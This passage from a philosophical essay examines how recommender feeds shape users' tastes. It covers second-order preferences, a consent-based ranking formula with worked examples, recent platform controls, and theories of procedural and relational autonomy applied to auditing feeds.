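| Likes having this preference | "Righteous pleasure": enjoys long history podcasts and is glad to | "Righteous hatred": can't stand pranks that humiliate strangers and is glad not to |
| Dislikes having this preference | "Guilty pleasure": enjoys celebrity gossip and wishes otherwise | "Guilty hatred": finds local news dull and wishes otherwise |

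A preference about one's current tastes is different from a preference about one's future tastes. The gossip fan may dislike the habit and still intend to keep it for life. One of the paper's authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them more, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. Ashton and Franklin think a recommender can fail such people by giving them tastes they did not want to acquire or by preventing them from changing tastes they wanted to leave behind.

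People also have preferences about what changes their preferences, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Most people welcome self-development, in which their tastes change because they chose to gain knowledge or experience. But they object to manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes their tastes without their permission, whether openly or in secret.

Suppose Ruth enjoys outrage posts and wants to stop enjoying them. She would be content for the feed to show her fewer of them until the taste faded, but she would object if it made every outrage post slow to load so that she came to associate outrage with irritation, even if this worked faster.

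### Why the cause of a change is not enough

Ashton and Franklin challenge the proposals by Everitt, Carroll and Farquhar, which deal with the causes of preference change. Some users like how content changes them, so knowing that a recommender caused a shift isn't enough to tell whether the user wanted it. To find that out, the recommender has to learn the user's second-order preferences.

Suppose Ruth's feed stops showing outrage posts, and she loses interest in them as quickly as Marta lost interest in long articles after they disappeared from her feed. The two changes have similar causes, but only Ruth asked for hers.

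Second-order preferences could also distinguish Bob from Diana, which no rule based on their scores could do because the scores are identical. If Diana, when tired, wishes she liked exercise, and Bob, in his ordinary state, has no wish to become a believer, a system that recorded this could nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If Diana has no such wish, the system would have no reason to treat her differently.

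The argument is strongest against penalties and budgets, and weaker against the methods of Everitt and Farquhar, which do not forbid a system from changing people. The cause of a change also still matters. Ruth objects to slow loading as a cause, and a feed can't accommodate that objection without information about how its methods affect her.

### Asking, forecasting and ranking

If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could request the user's permission before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but not its effect on them. They do not say how a feed would rank posts this way, but we can work out the steps for two users.

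Owen rates string quartets 3 out of 10 and pop songs 7, and wants to grow to enjoy classical music. Ruth rates outrage posts 8 and gardening posts 7, and wants outrage posts to lose their appeal. The platform has to ask them about these wishes, because its log records only that Owen skips quartets and Ruth watches outrage posts to the end.

Next, the platform forecasts how its recommendations would change these tastes. It could run a randomized trial among volunteers who want the same change. Suppose it estimates from the trial that the first quartet of the day raises Owen's liking for quartets by 0.05 points, and each outrage post raises Ruth's liking for outrage by 0.02. Real forecasts would be less certain, and repetition could even put Owen off quartets, as it did with the abstract paintings.

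The platform then asks for Owen's consent. Asking about every item would be tiresome, and nobody has a view about a shift of 0.05 points, so he could instead consent to a plan, such as a quartet a day for three months. The platform would first tell him that most people in the trial came to enjoy quartets more, but one in five enjoyed them less. He might agree only if each piece comes with a short explanation, because he wants to learn what to listen for, not just get used to the sound.

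Finally, the feed could rank items by

score = liking now + λ × d × forecast change in taste

where d is 1 if the user wants the taste to grow, −1 if the user wants it to shrink, and 0 if the user has expressed no wish. The number λ sets how much enjoyment the user will give up now for a wanted change. Here it is 100.

| User and item | Liking now | Forecast change | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
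| Owen, quartet | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 8 |
| Owen, pop song | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ruth, outrage post | 8 | 0.02 | −1 | 6 |
| Ruth, gardening post | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Owen gets a quartet and Ruth gets a gardening post, the opposite of what they would get if the feed ranked items by present liking. If a second quartet on the same day would raise Owen's liking by only 0.01, the second quartet scores 4, and the feed goes back to showing him pop songs.

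Owen's result depends on λ. When λ is 50, a quartet scores 5.5 and he never hears one. He would also have to say how far he wants his taste to develop. The formula would keep cultivating it for as long as it could grow, but he may want only to enjoy an occasional concert with his wife. For Ruth, the formula stops the feed from strengthening her taste for outrage, but nobody knows whether the taste would then fade.

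### What feeds miss, and what they can reveal

Brown argues that current feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that is a poor guide to those desires. When Ruth watches an outrage post, for example, the feed shows her more of them.

Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people don't use their phones the way they want to. But it concerns how much time they spend, and a person can want to spend less time on videos without wanting to enjoy them less.

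"By design" may also be too strong. X's formula gives a large negative weight to tapping "not interested", and Ruth could use that button to act on her wish. The tap would still be ambiguous, because people also use the button on posts that bore them.

Brown also thinks feeds can help people understand themselves, as Ellie House's did. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who learn their own minds from an algorithm's generalizations about others stop making them up for themselves. Brown replies that House's and Hao's feeds led them to ask a question about themselves, which they answered on their own rather than simply accepting the algorithm's answer.

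More control could make such discoveries rarer. If Spotify had played House only what she asked for, she would probably not have asked for a "sapphic" playlist. Brown suggests that a feed could show users which groups have similar tastes to theirs and ask whether they want more of what those groups enjoy. A rule requiring consent before any shift in taste would have the same drawback as complete control. The formula used for Owen and Ruth is more permissive because it leaves out changes in taste that the user has expressed no wish about.

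### When an instruction conflicts with behaviour

Platforms have recently begun to ask users what they want. Instagram began testing a control called Your Algorithm for its short videos in October 2025, and extended it in 2026 to the Explore page and then the main feed, according to Social Media Today. The control lists the topics that the system infers a user likes, and the user can remove some and add others. Users cannot ask for fewer ads, according to the subtitle of Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

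Facebook's version goes further because, since October 2026, users have been able to type what they want to see more or less of, and Facebook may ask a follow-up question when they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). TikTok relies on topic sliders and keyword filters, and announced that AI would extend the filters to similar words (TikTok, 2025). These controls work for a subject such as home renovation, but outrage is a tone that can accompany any subject, so Ruth would find it easier to describe in a sentence than to filter by keyword.

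These controls test only part of the scheme. The platforms describe asking users what they want and re-ranking their feeds, but they don't describe forecasting how a request will change someone's tastes. They also present the controls as a way to serve current interests, whereas Owen's wish concerns what will matter to him next year. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, quotes Meta as promising recommendations that reflect "what matters to you right now".

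Some requests also wear off quickly. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period. On Threads, another Meta app, users can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to ask for more or less of something, and the request changes their feed for three days (Meta, 2026). Three days is long enough to follow a tournament, but too short to learn to enjoy string quartets. When the extra weight ends, the log will contain skips for most of the quartets Owen asked for.

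In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. Meta says it combines instructions with its existing signals, so a user who asks for fewer such posts cannot tell when the request might stop having an effect.

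Behaviour can outweigh explicit requests because it produces far more data. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, Meta (2022) contrasted the scarce data from these buttons with the billions of examples that likes and other interactions generate. Suppose a system gave one written instruction the weight of 50 skipped posts, and each watched post offset one skipped post. If Ruth asked for less outrage and then watched five outrage posts a day, her viewing would cancel her request in ten days.

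But her watching is not evidence that she has changed her mind. She asked for help because she enjoys outrage, so anyone who believed her would expect her to keep watching it. Owen's skipping is equally predictable. A system that lets behaviour override instructions will therefore tend to work well for people whose instructions match their habits and fail those who want to change.

The argument for letting behaviour count is that people change their minds, and few go back to the settings to say so. If Owen has skipped every quartet for a year, he may have given up, but the platform could ask him instead of guessing. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" could adapt to behaviour if the user knows it will. Outsiders could check whether an excluded topic returns early. The European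 Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend that feedback controls have lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

### Whether these preferences are any safer from the feed

A feed can change second-order preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change what users want to want and then change their tastes with their approval. They do not know how easy this would be, but they expect second-order preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Even if they are right, years of using the same feed can still change a preference that changes slowly.

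Suppose Ruth's feed also shows her many posts that praise anger as the mark of a caring citizen. A year later she enjoys outrage as much as before, but she now approves of enjoying it. If she spends 40 of every 100 minutes on outrage, the share of her viewing that she approves of has risen from 60% to 100% without any change in what she watches. A platform that targeted this share would score as well as if it had replaced all 40 minutes with posts she already approved of.

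The argument against preference targets therefore also applies to second-order preferences. A platform can reduce the danger by following Ruth's wish when it ranks her posts, but not scoring the ranking by how many users say their wishes have come true. Changing her wish then doesn't raise the ranking's score, though the wish may still change.

There is also no obvious place to stop adding orders of preference. Ruth might suspect that she disapproves of outrage only because her mother did, and wish that she didn't mind enjoying it. That is a third-order preference, and Ashton and Franklin allow for any number of higher orders. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, which leaves no further question to settle. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only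 desires, and that being about other desires does not explain why they should have more authority.

In practice the regress is the smaller problem, because few people have third-order wishes about videos, and a platform can stop asking when a user has no further doubts. Watson's objection is harder to answer, because Ruth's pleasure in outrage may be harmless and her guilt mistaken. If so, a platform that always chose her feed according to her guilt would serve her badly. When she enjoys something she disapproves of, the platform has a reason to ask her about both reactions, but not to assume that the disapproval is right.

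### People with no view

Many users may never have thought about how they want their tastes to change. Brown quotes Jonathan Stray and colleagues, who found that many people see no value in using the controls platforms provide. Brown notes that this finding covers buttons such as "See fewer posts like this", and that people might respond differently to a system they could talk to. The experiment with phone limits also suggests that people who ignore a button may still have strong wishes, though its volunteers may have been unusually worried about their phone use.

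Asking everyone would produce more answers, but some people would form their preferences only because they were asked. Brown's example is a lawyer who begins to want to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. A platform that asked "Would you like to enjoy outrage less?" might prompt different wishes from one that asked "Would you like to care more about injustice?"

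For people who state no wish, d is 0 and the formula ranks posts by present liking alone, so their tastes can drift as they would under any myopic feed. If one user in twenty stated a wish, the scheme would do nothing for the other nineteen, and the platform would still need another way to decide how far, and in which direction, their feeds may change them. Trattner similarly argues that controls in general cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

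### Wanting a taste one has never had

Owen may not understand what he is wishing for, because he has never loved a string quartet and cannot know what he would gain from loving one. L. A. Paul's doubts about transformative choices apply to him on a small scale.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a reply. She argues that people can rationally work towards valuing something they do not yet fully appreciate. A student in a music appreciation class may have to promise herself a treat for staying attentive to the end of a symphony. She knows this is a poor reason to listen, and she hopes to replace it with a better one as she learns to hear what is in the music. Callard calls such a reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a reason the person cannot yet grasp. Someone who wants to know about quartets only to impress colleagues is different, because he already understands what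 he is after.

If Callard is right, Owen's wish still counts despite his ignorance, but his ignorance limits what he can consent to. He can agree to three months of trying, but he cannot knowingly agree to become a person who rates quartets 8, because he does not know what such a person hears in them. The platform should therefore treat his goal as provisional and let him revise it as he learns.

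Aspiration is also something Owen does himself. If a feed made him fond of quartets by playing them in the background while he cooked, he would have the liking he asked for without having learned to listen. He might be delighted, or he might feel that learning to listen was what he had wanted. He may also need guidance from people who already have the taste. Threads has a crude version of this, because users can repost someone else's "Dear Algo" request to apply that person's wishes to their own feed, though again only for three days.

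Callard's account makes it harder to know when to stop. Aspiring listeners expect to be bored at first, so Owen's early skips are not a sign of failure. But if no amount of boredom counted as a reason to stop, the feed would resemble the assistant that kept Derek writing poems he hated. Owen could choose in advance a date on which the feed must ask him again whether to continue, and must make it as easy to say no as yes.

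If Owen says on that date that he loves quartets, the feed will have helped form the taste behind his answer, just as it did for Bob the believer. But Owen, unlike ordinary Bob, wanted the change before it began. House did not ask for her change either, but she was glad of it afterwards. A platform that counted only changes people had asked for would treat her new self-understanding the same way as Bob's conversion.

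## Judging how a preference was formed: procedural autonomy

A platform might distinguish House's change from Bob's by how each came about. House answered a question about herself, while repeated exposure converted Bob. On the view philosophers call procedural autonomy, a preference is a person's own if they formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever its content. A platform that took this view would ask how a user came to have their preferences, rather than which of them its feed satisfies.

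According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often combine competence conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, with authenticity conditions, which cover whether a desire is in some sense the person's own. Most users of a feed are competent adults, so the dispute over recommender systems is mainly about authenticity.

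### A year with one commentator

Suppose Simon is recently divorced and has never taken much interest in politics. In January his feed shows him a clip in which a commentator named Hale explains why rents are so high, and he watches it to the end. The feed then shows him more of Hale, mostly after midnight, when Simon is most likely to keep watching. By December it has shown him 600 of Hale's clips and 12 by people who disagree with Hale. Simon now watches Hale every night and sends him money. He says Hale is right about housing, and he is glad to have found him.

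*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) sets out two conditions for autonomy that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed. The person must identify with the desire after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to them. Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence. Simon clearly identifies with his devotion. Whether he does so independently depends on whether a year of midnight clips is more like hypnosis, which subverts people's judgment, or a course of lectures, which can improve it. Colburn notes that Dworkin admitted he had no general account of the difference.

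In 1991 John Christman proposed judging a desire by how the person reacted, or would have reacted, while it was developing. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the test's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Second, the lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

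In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later moved the test to the present, asking whether people would now feel deeply alienated from a trait if they reflected on how they came to have it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it is not autonomous. But people can dislike a trait's history and still accept the trait, as when someone thinks their upbringing was too strict but is content with how they turned out. So Simon may resent what the feed did and still be autonomous in his devotion to Hale.

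Alfred Mele argues that people are not responsible for what they do when a sudden, radical change in their values, made without their consent, leaves them with no effective motive from their old values to act otherwise. In his example in *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025), manipulators replace the values of an exceptionally kind woman, who worked hard to become kind, with those of a ruthless killer overnight. His condition concerns moral responsibility, but he applied similar ideas to autonomy in a 1995 book. Simon's devotion grew over a year and did not reverse his values, so the condition does not rule out that it is autonomous. This does not show that the devotion is autonomous, because there may be other ways to lose autonomy.

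For Colburn, people are autonomous only if they would judge their aims valuable on reflection and nothing undermines the independence of that reflection. A covert explanation, like the one behind the fox's opinion of the grapes, undermines independence. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Viewers want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they may give up the desire or find other reasons to keep it, but the frames alone no longer explain it.

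Suppose Simon is devoted to Hale mainly because a familiar voice keeps him company at night, but believes that Hale's arguments persuaded him. The table shows how the tests apply if he then learns how his devotion formed.

| Simon's reaction | Christman in 1991 | Christman later | Mele | Colburn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does not mind, and still values Hale's arguments | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not excluded | Autonomous only once he knows |
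| He would have stopped the feed if he had noticed, but still values Hale's arguments | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Not excluded | Autonomous only once he knows |
| He is disgusted by his devotion and wants to be rid of it | Probably not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not excluded | Not autonomous |

The verdicts on Christman's tests assume that Simon's reflection meets their other conditions. Under Christman's later test, if Simon's devotion would survive learning the truth, it was his own all along. On Colburn's account, it becomes his own only when he learns the truth and has other reasons to continue. A platform could therefore tell its users everything, find that most are happy to carry on, and still have failed Colburn's test for the whole previous year.

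*Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner 2011) argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Many harmless attachments might have covert explanations, including friendships that began with familiarity. But *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) proposes that satisfying a preference makes our lives go well only if the preference has no covert explanation. If this is right, a platform that serves Simon more Hale may raise his satisfaction without doing him any good.

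Richard Pettigrew thinks a preference's authority depends on how it formed. His *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and from society. By looking after the child, Holt comes to see dull, repetitive games as a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks these new preferences can support genuine consent to a second child, because they came from close attention to what being a parent involves. They would not have the same authority if Holt had acquired them to avoid punishment, or because society had hidden other ways of thinking.

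Pettigrew does not discuss recommenders, and a feed's influence need not be unjust pressure of this kind, but his distinction helps separate two aspects of Simon's case. Simon has paid close attention to Hale, which gave him a chance to make up his own mind. But with only 12 opposing clips out of 612, he had few resources for reaching a different view.

### What an auditor could check

These theories suggest that a feed should let users find out why items appear, show them alternatives, let them reverse a change, and not single them out for a known weakness. A platform has to decide whether to treat each property as a ranking target that the feed maximizes, a constraint that it must obey, or an audit standard that outsiders check but the feed never trains on.

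To check whether users can find out why items appear, auditors could first test whether the feed's explanations are true. If the explanation is that Simon sees Hale because he follows a housing group, they could copy his account, remove the group from the copy and see whether Hale ranks lower. They could then test Christman's hypothetical question with an experiment. They would tell a random half of Hale's devoted viewers how many clips the feed had shown them, at what hours and how few came from critics, and send the other half a message of similar length about something else. If 22% of the informed viewers and 6% of the others then wanted to lose their interest in Hale, learning the history would have raised that share by 16 percentage points.

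The accuracy of explanations can be a constraint, but the share of users who disavow a preference should be used only as an audit standard. A feed rewarded for keeping that share low could do so by making users feel better about its influence, or by describing the history of their preferences so dully that nobody took it in.

Simon's exposure to alternatives is easier to measure. Of the clips he saw from Hale and Hale's critics, about 2% were from the critics, and a platform could impose a minimum of, say, 10%. This minimum should be a constraint, because if it were another term in the weighted sum, enough predicted watch time could make up for leaving the critics out. Auditors would also need to check quality, since a feed could fill the quota with clips in which Hale's opponents look foolish. They could ask those opponents' supporters to pick clips that represent them well. In several of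 the field experiments, more balanced content hardly changed people's opinions, but that does not count against this property, because its purpose is to give Simon the means to reconsider, whether or not he changes his mind.

Being able to reverse a change matters because, as Christman points out, insight alone is not enough. An unwilling addict may understand his craving perfectly and still be unable to resist it. The ability to shed a value matters even more in Mele's case of Athena, an imaginary being who comes into existence with a full set of values and no past. Mele argued in 1995 that she could hold those values autonomously, other things being equal, because she could get rid of any of them.

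Auditors could therefore run the trial proposed for Marta's long articles in reverse, counting how often a commentator's clips return after people reset their feeds to get rid of them. The reset should also offer to remove accounts that the feed led people to follow, since those accounts kept shaping people's feeds in the X experiment. A platform can accept a limit on how often the clips return as a constraint. No platform can guarantee that people have lost interest in the clips, so that should be left to an audit.

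To test for selection by weakness, auditors could give the ranking system two copies of Simon's record that differ only in signs of loneliness, such as late-night sessions and searches about divorce. If the system predicts a 60% chance that he will finish a Hale clip when the record includes those signs and a 30% chance when it doesn't, the feed is ranking Hale higher because Simon seems lonely. Using those signs is not always wrong, because they might also lead the feed to show him a video about a local walking group. Someone has to decide which weaknesses count and for which content. A platform could then forbid its system to use those signs when it ranks political clips, and auditors could check whether the system was inferring loneliness from other data.

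Bonicalzi and colleagues explain why auditors should examine the feed's design as well as its effects. They distinguish descriptive autonomy, actually governing oneself, from normative autonomy, the right to be treated as able to do so. If a feed targets Simon's loneliness and he recognizes what it is doing, he keeps his descriptive autonomy, but the platform has still violated his right.

They also divide theories of descriptive autonomy into internalist ones, which require people to act from motives they recognize as their own, and externalist ones, which also require people to respond to reasons that others could recognize. Simon might easily meet an internalist condition and fail an externalist one. Researchers could test this by showing him clear evidence that Hale had invented a rent figure and seeing whether he trusted Hale's next figure less. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that recommendations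 can support both kinds of autonomy, by helping people express themselves or by reducing an overwhelming number of options to a few they can think about.

So far, researchers have called for measures of autonomy more than they have built them. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, observed that no one had formally defined respect for autonomy in this setting, and proposed drawing on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that treats autonomy as an innate need and has ways to measure it experimentally. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists some existing questionnaires, including one on how easily people stick to their aims and accomplish their goals.

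Such questionnaires could show that a feed makes its users feel helpless, but they are poor evidence of how a particular taste was formed. Simon may feel more in command of his life since he found Hale, but that would not show how he acquired the taste. The questionnaires would also make bad ranking targets, because a feed could improve its users' answers by lowering their ambitions.

### When the feed has shaped the verdict

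Suppose Simon reads his history and says he is grateful that the feed showed him the truth. A year of Hale in his feed may have produced that gratitude too. The encyclopedia notes that this brings back the regress of higher-order preferences, since each judgment would need another to justify it.

Christman tries to stop the regress by excluding reflection under distorting influences. His examples include drugs, intimidation and an education that leaves people hardly any opportunity to question what they have learned. He says these factors guarantee a particular result, which a feed rarely does. If Simon came to believe from Hale's clips that all of Hale's critics are liars, he became less likely to disavow his devotion but could still do so. The exclusion would apply more easily to a cult than to a feed that slightly biases many people's judgments.

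Paul Benson raised a related objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. He describes a successful student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she would not have resisted them even if she had paid attention to how she was absorbing them. She therefore passes Christman's 1991 test, although her case looks like a clear loss of autonomy.

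A platform can at least measure how much a verdict depends on recent exposure to the feed. It could pay a random half of its volunteers to stay off the feed for a month before they read their histories. If 40% of the people who stayed away disavow the preference, compared with 22% of those who kept using the feed, the feed was affecting the verdict. The answers of those who stayed away are not neutral either, because they will have had other influences. If both groups disavow the preference equally often, the feed may still have had an effect that lasts longer than a month.

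Quante (2013) argues in *Autonomous by Default* that the test is too weak if it excludes only deep alienation, because a person may be seriously at odds with a trait without wanting to repudiate it. Simon might feel embarrassed by his devotion every morning and still pass. But if any alienation disqualified a preference, hardly anyone's preferences would qualify. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous until someone raises a specific challenge. That suits platforms, which cannot interview everyone. They could take users at their word and investigate when, for example, an audit finds that a ranking responds to signs of loneliness.

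### People who do not know their own history

Christman accepts that almost no one could say how they came to like what they like. He cites research showing that people misidentify the causes of their behaviour and explain their successes and failures in ways that flatter them. He also discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin but decides on reflection that he feels only a friend's concern for her. Jude's jealousy is better evidence of his feelings than his considered judgment is.

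Christman replies that a person can have authority to speak for themselves without being an expert on themselves. He is writing about political legitimacy, where citizens state their own values because others owe them that respect, not because they have perfect insight. The reply works when a platform uses Simon's answer to decide whether to show him more Hale or less, since it is his feed and his decision. But if the platform cites his answer as evidence that its influence was harmless, it is relying on his knowledge of what happened to him, which may be no better than Jude's.

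A person's exposure to a feed is easier to trace than their childhood influences, because platforms keep records. Nobody can list every remark that made a person love the sea, but a platform can tell Simon when he first saw Hale and how often he saw him after midnight. Simon still has to work out from this history how his preference formed, because the records cannot show whether Hale's arguments or his companionship won Simon over, or what Simon would have believed without the feed.

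### A sound procedure with a servile result

Suppose Simon passes every test, but his devotion consists in letting Hale think for him. He no longer forms opinions about taxes or schools until he has heard Hale's. Feminist philosophers have long discussed a similar case, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She does all this willingly, so on a purely procedural theory she may be autonomous.

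Substantive theorists think this shows that a good procedure is not enough for autonomy. On strong versions of the view, a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous, however it was formed. On weaker versions, autonomy requires attitudes such as self-respect, which Simon may have lost. Marilyn Friedman takes a middle position. She argues that choosing a subservient role can be autonomous if it reflects a person's deepest concerns, but is less autonomous than rejecting such roles.

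Relational theorists emphasize people's circumstances. Marina Oshana argues that people are autonomous only if they have real power over important parts of their lives, however well they reflect. Andrea Westlund allows that someone can autonomously defer to others, as long as they are answerable for it when people challenge them. If Simon's sister objects to something Hale said, Westlund's test is whether Simon can respond himself or only sends her another clip.

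Proceduralists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about whether lives of obedience are bad, and that the conditions for endorsing such a life are already strict. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, would look at competence and consent over time, so someone may defer to another person today if they took on the deferential role competently or competently continue in it.

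For a political feed, the proceduralists have the stronger argument. A platform that applied a strong substantive test would have to decide which commentators' followers are servile, and it would probably be quicker to say so of followers whose commentator its managers disliked. Relational theories offer a more practical option, which is to make it easy for Simon to find Hale's critics and stop following Hale, without judging whether Hale deserves his loyalty. But this does not help someone who has those opportunities and never wants to use them.

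### Meeting the conditions while maximizing watch time

A platform could satisfy all four audit properties and still rank everything else by engagement. Suppose it tests 50 versions of its explanation page, and 20 meet a rule that 80% of users must understand the explanation. If it chooses whichever of those 20 produces the most watch time, it will tend to pick one that users understand but that gives them little reason to change anything.

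A procedural test also cannot rank two preferences that both pass it, so it cannot replace the preference score as a ranking target. If Nadia came to like quarrel videos with full knowledge, plenty of alternatives and an easy way back, her January preference for documentaries and her June preference for quarrel videos may both be her own, and the test gives the platform no reason to favor either.

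Walker (2014), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, argues that medical ethics uses an inadequate notion of autonomy, but that adequate notions do not tell doctors which particular choices they must respect. This suggests that a correct account of autonomy could also be of little use for deciding which video to recommend next.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that an AI system serving one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences. They argue that the system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

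Preferences remain useful as evidence of the standards people apply. Developers often train AI assistants on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, when people pick the less harmful answer, they are applying a standard of harmlessness, and the system learns to approximate that standard rather than their personal wants. A platform could similarly ask viewers whether a clip states the opposing case fairly, rather than whether they want more clips like it.

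The feed could still influence the answers. After a year of watching Hale, Simon might call all of Hale's clips fair, and a score based on his ratings would rise. If the target is fairness, the platform can treat that rise as a possible measurement error and compare Simon's ratings with those of people who have never used the feed, or check them against what Hale's opponents actually said. But if the target is Simon's preference, his changed answer is what the platform set out to satisfy.

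This works only if people agree on what a feed is for. Hale's supporters and critics might agree that a news feed should present each side's best arguments, even though they would never agree on which side is right. But they might not agree that the feed is a news service, since many people open it to relax. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for separate standards for each narrow task, so a feed that mixes politics, comedy and gardening may need several standards and a rule for dividing a user's time among the topics.

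The standards for entertainment would also leave many choices open. A good librarian checks that a history book is reliable and then asks what the reader enjoys. A feed that had ruled out every misleading or cruel video would still have to choose between a comedy sketch and a video about tomatoes, and it could base that choice on little except the user's tastes, which it had helped to form.
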